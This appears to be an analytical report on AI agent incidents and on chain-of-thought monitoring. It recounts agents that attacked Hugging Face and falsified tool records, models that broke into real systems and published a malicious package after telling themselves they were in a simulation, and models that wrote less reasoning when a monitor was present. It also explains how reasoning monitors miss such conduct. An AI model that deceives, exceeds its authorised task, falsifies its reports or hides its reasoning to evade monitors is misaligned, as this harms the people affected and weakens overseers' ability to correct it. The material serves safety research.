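These findings depend on the assumption that the agents' reasoning matches the process that led to each action. Wijk and colleagues checked whether agents that tried to falsify their tool records also falsified their reasoning, and found no sign of it. But one agent reasoned that its thoughts were not necessarily logged, and agents that expect someone to read their reasoning might write something different.

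### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Its report makes several claims, some stronger than others.

The filters against cyber misuse would probably have flagged high-risk answers in ExploitGym, and Wijk and colleagues also think they would have blocked many of the attack's steps. But they would also have flagged the assigned work, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack a program. OpenAI had turned the filters off for this reason. The filters could not have distinguished an attack on the test program, which OpenAI had ordered, from an attack on Hugging Face.

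OpenAI also makes a claim about auto-review, a feature in which a second model examines tool calls that need special permission before they run. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. This claim is more relevant because such a reviewer can consider whether an action fits the task. However, OpenAI does not report how many harmless actions auto-review would have flagged, and it chose transcripts that it already knew were part of an attack.

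The investigation itself gives a reason to be cautious about AI reviewers. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it sound harmless. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and it did not make clear that the change was malicious. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. A reviewer that treats other agents' approval as permission would miss the unauthorised delegation it is supposed to catch.

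OpenAI also found that agents were far less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions of its public products, which could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. This is prevention rather than monitoring, and its effect on a group is hard to predict. If the reduction had applied evenly, about 7 of the 700 attackers would have remained. That might still have been enough, since a single agent found the credentials that the others used. But with so few agents willing to misbehave, the board might never have grown.

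OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has expanded the system since July, when it covered mainly internal coding agents and not research tests. The alert might still have come too late for a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. On 9 July, almost two days before the Hugging Face breach, agents broke into a program that the customer was running on Modal's service.

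An early alert would have prevented the attack only if someone had stopped the agents. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June and traced it to the right test, but advised against stopping the test. The company has since changed its rule, and on-call teams are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If this rule had applied in June, the responders would have been expected to pause the test, provided they had classed the alert as severe.

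### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. The period it chose, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the notes from May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators had seven agreed questions and could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They also couldn't run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

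OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases other passages. The report states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and the report includes some of them.

They spent six days at OpenAI in total. They estimated that agents in their set of transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. Agents had also communicated through other services, and the copy of the board did not include those messages.

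Nobody could have read all of this in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than they could check. In one early draft, it left a large amount of data out of a chart, and it also reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had. The model was most dependable on questions whose answers could be checked, such as which agent had written a message, and its judgements about motives deserve less confidence.

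Critics objected that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation can redact the findings and decide whether to invite the investigators back. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. They acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from allowing such investigations influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

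Their report does contain findings awkward for OpenAI, including the falsified records, and they obtained the larger set of transcripts by pointing out that the first set was incomplete. The criticism is stronger for the subjects they were not allowed to examine. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but does not say which findings. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the run continued after 27 June.

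## What the logs do not show about reasoning: tests of reasoning monitors

Wijk and colleagues could suggest why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI had kept the agents' chains of thought. Many investigators would have less evidence. Suppose an orchestrator tells a sub-agent to "clear out old records before Friday's audit", and the sub-agent deletes two years of invoices that the auditors need. The sub-agent may have misunderstood which records counted as old. It may have realised that the orchestrator wanted to keep the invoices from the auditors, and complied. Or it may have had its own aim, such as destroying evidence of a mistake it had made earlier.

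The delegation log would be the same in all three cases, and more detail might not help. Even if the action log showed that the sub-agent opened the invoices before deleting them, the sub-agent could have been checking their dates, confirming that the auditors would want them, or looking for its own mistake. A gateway can resolve the ambiguity in Mishra and Sharad's events by attaching an identifier to each event as it happens, but it can't identify a motive that way.

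The right response to an agent's action depends on why the agent took it. *Why did my model do that*, an article on investigating models' motives, gives the example of a coding agent that has put a bug in the code that monitors it. The agent may just have been confused, although the bug looks like an attempt to escape oversight. If so, clearer instructions might be enough, but a company might have to withdraw an agent that was trying to escape.

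Some suspicious behaviour turns out to have a harmless cause. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated web search results after testers planted fake defamatory content about Anthropic in the real results. A closer look suggested that the model had taken the planted text for a prompt injection, which it was trained to resist.

### Running the task again with a changed request

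An investigator can test the three explanations by running the task again with one thing changed, because each predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Change to the task | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent misunderstood | State that "old" means more than seven years | The sub-agent keeps the invoices |
| It knowingly followed a bad instruction | Remove the instruction but leave the audit and the invoices | The deletions stop |
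| It had an aim of its own | Remove the instruction, then also remove its earlier mistake from the invoices | The deletions continue at first, then stop |

The last test works only if the investigator has guessed the right aim. The others can also mislead, since an agent that wants to delete the invoices might hold back when an explicit rule forbids it. *Model Incrimination* provides six environments for practicing this kind of work, in which models behave in concerning ways and investigators have to find out whether malign intent was the cause.

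A single repeat proves little. In a recent project on explaining models' behaviour, Anthropic measured the effect of each prompt change over 30 responses. Even with 30 responses, if half are harmful, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so detecting small effects would take many more runs.

### A break-in that Anthropic explained twice

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were instructed to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional company's machine and told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them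 to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic at first put this down to a misunderstanding, since the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. Its researchers had restarted the run from several points, changed what the model saw, and measured what it did next:

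| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the internet was real, shortly before the model committed to the upload | The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in about 45% |
| A line stating plainly that the server was live on the public internet | No run continued by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated way to upload the package |
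| A reminder of the task's limits as the last message | The model stopped at once in 90% of runs |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | The model stopped at once in 40% of runs |

If the model had simply misunderstood, evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less often. But a model determined to attack real companies would not have stopped when it read one plain sentence. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. In a further test, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each of the original tool results on its own. They judged 79% of the results to be from real systems, while the model had clearly done so for only about 1% during the incident.

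Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company in one of these exercises, but for a different reason. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the task because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer limits on the task would therefore probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5, although the two cases would look much alike in a record of requests and actions.

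The edited runs began partway through, so the model may have continued an attack partly because the transcript already contained one. Anthropic was also investigating its own models and relied heavily on other models to classify their answers. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. Few customers could run such tests, which require the original transcript, a copy of the environment and continued access to the same model. Wijk and colleagues did not have continued access to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

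### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Reading an agent's reasoning is much quicker than rerunning its task, so developers have tried to measure how much a reader can learn from it. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). In their usage, monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can infer particular facts about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. One model performs a task, a second model answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers compare that answer with the truth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which repeats the tests on a newer model, describes three types:

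- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

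The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25 on average.

OpenAI compares monitors that are given different parts of the record. All of them get the task. One also gets the chain of thought, another gets the actions and outputs instead, and a full-context monitor gets both. In both the original and later tests, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions. Monitoring also generally worked better when the model being monitored reasoned at greater length, presumably because this leaves more evidence.

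How much a monitor gains from seeing a model's reasoning depends on the kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that highly destructive actions were often incriminating enough to flag without it. But if a model does badly on a test, its actions may not reveal whether it lacked the ability or was holding back. The deleted invoices present the same difficulty. A monitor could easily find the deletion, but the best evidence of whether it was intentional or a mistake would be in the reasoning.

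A high score also doesn't guarantee that the monitor reads the reasoning correctly. On some coding tasks, the monitor wrongly flagged honest results from GPT-5.6 Sol because the model's reasoning mentioned shortcuts it had tried and then undone. An investigator who found similar passages would have to check them against the agent's actions before accusing it.

### How often models disclose a hint

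A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model picks C without a hint but switches to B when a hint points to B, the hint probably influenced the choice. The researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged this influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Anthropic's researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired results, in a way that led models to exploit hints more often. The models then mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

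Other results vary widely:

| Study | Model | How often it acknowledged the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans, 2025 | DeepSeek model without reasoning training | 7% |
| Young, 2026 | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 open-weight models | 39.7% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of the 12 | 89.9% |

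*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported a higher figure for DeepSeek-R1 than Anthropic did, so the result depends on the cues and on how researchers judge the answers. Young applied three methods of judging to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Differences of that size between studies may therefore be weak evidence about the models. But the gap between 7% and 59% is much too large to explain this way, and suggests that reasoning training makes models more faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, but found that reasoning models were still not entirely faithful.

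In Young's tests, models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to someone else's preferred answer (53.9%). The second kind of hint is probably the closest to delegation, where an investigator may want to know whether an agent acted only because another agent asked it to. Young also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

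These results probably apply more to quick decisions than to long plans. A model can copy a hinted answer with almost no reasoning, so it has little need to write the hint down. But a model planning a break-in over several hours may have to write out intermediate steps to keep track of them.

A hint test also detects only one of the three kinds of unfaithfulness that Davies and Bearman (2026) distinguish in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. It detects when a model justifies an answer it had already settled on. A model may also need the extra computation that comes with writing, although the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Finally, a model may encode information in its choice of words that an ordinary reader cannot see. Researchers can test for this by paraphrasing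 the reasoning and checking whether performance drops.

A chain of thought can also be very useful to a monitor without being fully faithful. It might leave out why an agent chose to start with the oldest invoices but state plainly that the agent was deleting them to mislead the auditors. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats faithfulness and monitorability as separate links in a chain that, for agents, continues from reasoning to action and from action to monitoring.

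### Less written reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Reasoning monitors looked fairly promising in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person could follow several leading models' reasoning, and whether that reasoning contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The models did well on both tests. Emmons and colleagues warned that their method measured default behaviour and could not replace tests of models trying to evade a monitor.

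OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The longer system card attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, the difference between the two models narrowed but remained on some tests. On some health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

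Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In one test, however, the score rose because Astra hid confidential figures less skilfully than GPT-5.6 Sol. With full context, monitors still did worse on Astra at most lengths.

In Anthropic's 2025 study, unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than faithful ones, whereas OpenAI found that monitors generally did better when models wrote more. The two results are compatible, because a model may write more when it is constructing a justification and still reveal more overall when it has a larger reasoning budget.

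Several measurements show how much had changed between the two models. The UK's AISI made those in the second and third rows:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, at 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
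| Deliberate wrong answers that a reasoning monitor caught after OpenAI told the model to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The maths result matters because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down leaves nothing for a reasoning monitor to read. AISI cautions that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. But deciding whether to accept another agent's request seems much quicker than solving a competition maths problem, so a model like Astra could probably do it without writing down a reason.

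Astra also wrote less when it knew about a monitor. OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told the model that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Some of the attacks involved no written reasoning. A full-context monitor still caught every one because the actions were obviously harmful. In this test, OpenAI could have detected the attack without the reasoning, but an investigator might have had no explanation for it.

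OpenAI got more encouraging results when it asked Astra to secretly solve difficult maths problems while doing programming work. The model needed written reasoning to solve these problems, and a full-context monitor always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so the main risk is misbehaviour that needs little or no written reasoning.

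OpenAI released Astra mainly because it appeared to behave better. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, 34 of Astra's responses were flagged for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 9.6% of cases Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had voiced this suspicion. That check misses suspicions that a model did not write down, though, and Astra tends to write less. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

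The cause of the decline is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning internally. Several experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design, according to Davies and Bearman. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, which increased during reinforcement learning.

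Other developers' models show a smaller or less clear change. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible and, after adjusting for length, the model had no more control over it than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Mythos Preview. The companies use different tests, so nobody can yet rank their models reliably.

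### Requests without reasons

Delegation creates a further gap, because an agent that receives a task normally gets the sender's message but not the reasoning behind it. The elements that Anthropic found necessary for a usable assignment in its research system do not include the orchestrator's reason for assigning the work.

In the invoice case, the sub-agent's reasoning might show only that the orchestrator had assigned the job. This would help explain why the sub-agent complied, but not why the orchestrator had the records deleted. The orchestrator's reasoning might show an innocent plan to save storage space, but not why the sub-agent included recent invoices. The investigator needs both sets of reasoning to tell whether the orchestrator gave a careless instruction or the sub-agent read it carelessly.

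A short message can also leave out the sender's doubts. Mythos 5 briefly wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, then decided it was probably in a simulation. If it had been an orchestrator and had passed on only the instruction to publish the package, a sub-agent would not have seen that doubt. Mythos 5's answers changed even within a single run when the software replaced its earlier messages with a summary. It almost never acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems shortly before the second summary, but did so in about 40% of answers shortly afterwards.

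Commercial customers usually can't fill this gap, because providers mostly withhold the raw reasoning and the summaries of it may be incomplete. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated hacking runs. A company could therefore have a record of every request its agents exchanged but little of the reasoning behind them.

The reasoning is harder to recover if the agents belong to different companies. If Dana's assistant and the travel agency's booking agent used models from different providers, each provider might hold half of the explanation for her €900 ticket. Even with shared audit records, an investigator would need both providers to cooperate to see the reasoning.

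Outside experts can't always read a model's reasoning either. Apollo Research compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders the raw text, and note that several companies did so for METR in a pilot assessment. Developers have reason to be cautious, because competitors could train their own models on the reasoning and because it sometimes contains dangerous information.

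Raw reasoning can also be hard to read. When OpenAI published extracts from sub-agents' reasoning in a report on another incident, it added plain-language interpretations. Davies and Bearman presume it did so because readers would have struggled with the originals. AISI found that Astra's reasoning was generally understandable but compressed, with more unclear phrases than the reasoning of earlier models. It also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became harder to read later in long tasks.

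An operator could require every assignment to include a reason, which would help with honest misunderstandings. But the sender would write that reason for the recipient, and it could be as false as GTG-1002's claim to be testing its clients' defences. Questioning the agent afterwards has similar problems. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to one set of follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read.

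### How much weight written reasoning can carry

Many researchers regard written reasoning as useful despite these faults. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called it a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The strongest evidence for this view is that monitors with access to the reasoning generally outperform those without it. An incomplete account of the model's computation can be enough for a monitor if the model often writes down enough to reveal what it is doing. The Hugging Face investigation also supports this view, because it relied on the agents' reasoning to explain the attack.

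Critics doubt that safety claims should rest on chain-of-thought monitoring. The article *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, such monitoring will very probably be unable to do what developers now rely on it for. An attack by Mythos 5 gives one reason for concern. When Anthropic ran new reasoning-based monitors on the transcript, they missed the attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as a simulation. Anthropic's separate live blocking monitors did catch such behaviour reliably.

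The disagreement is partly about which claim the reasoning has to support. If a sub-agent writes that it is deleting invoices to deceive the auditors, and then deletes them, the investigator has strong evidence of intent. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the deletion was a mistake. Suppose the investigator initially considers intent and error equally likely, and the monitor never flags an honest mistake. If the monitor catches 95% of intentional cases and flags nothing in this one, the probability of intent falls from 50% to about 5%. If it catches only 11%, the upper limit in OpenAI's test of deliberate wrong answers, the probability falls to about 47%.

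The 11% comes from a test in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so the figure could be much higher for an agent without that instruction. But an investigator can't assume it is higher, because agents with something to hide are the ones most likely to write less. A developer claiming that its agents have no harmful aims therefore needs evidence besides reasoning that looks harmless, such as repeated runs with changed requests or measurements of the model's internal activity. These methods also have weaknesses. For example, Anthropic used tools that translate internal activity into words, and warns that one of them can produce false explanations.

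OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It calls for ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought, and expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has also promised not to accept further declines "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models remain aligned, but has not said what that limit is.
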